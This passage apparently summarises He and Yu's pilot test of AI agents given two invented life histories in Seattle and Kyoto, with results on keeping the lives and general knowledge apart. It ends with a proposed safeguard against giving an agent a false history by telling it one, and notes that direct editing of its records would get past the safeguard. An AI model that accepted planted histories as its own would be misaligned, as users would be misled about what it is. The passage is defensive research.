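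The models with only a profile rarely mixed up the two lives. Nearly all their answers fitted neither one, so the pilot gives little support to the worry that such a model will readily describe a tea shop in Kyoto. The models had more trouble separating their general knowledge from what the character had learned. Two questions tested this, and only one of the 18 combinations of model and set-up got both right. The pilot shows that the test can work, but it had too few questions to give much indication of how well the models would do on the full version.

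The test has a more basic limit. It checks whether an agent's answers fit a record, not whether the agent's own experience produced that record. He and Yu wrote the lives in Seattle and Kyoto and supplied them to the models, so an instant agent with the right file could pass.

He and Yu propose a safeguard for agents that build up their own records. If a user tells an agent that it grew up in Paris, the agent should record only that the user said so. This would stop people from giving an agent a false history just by talking to it, but it would not stop someone who can edit those records directly.
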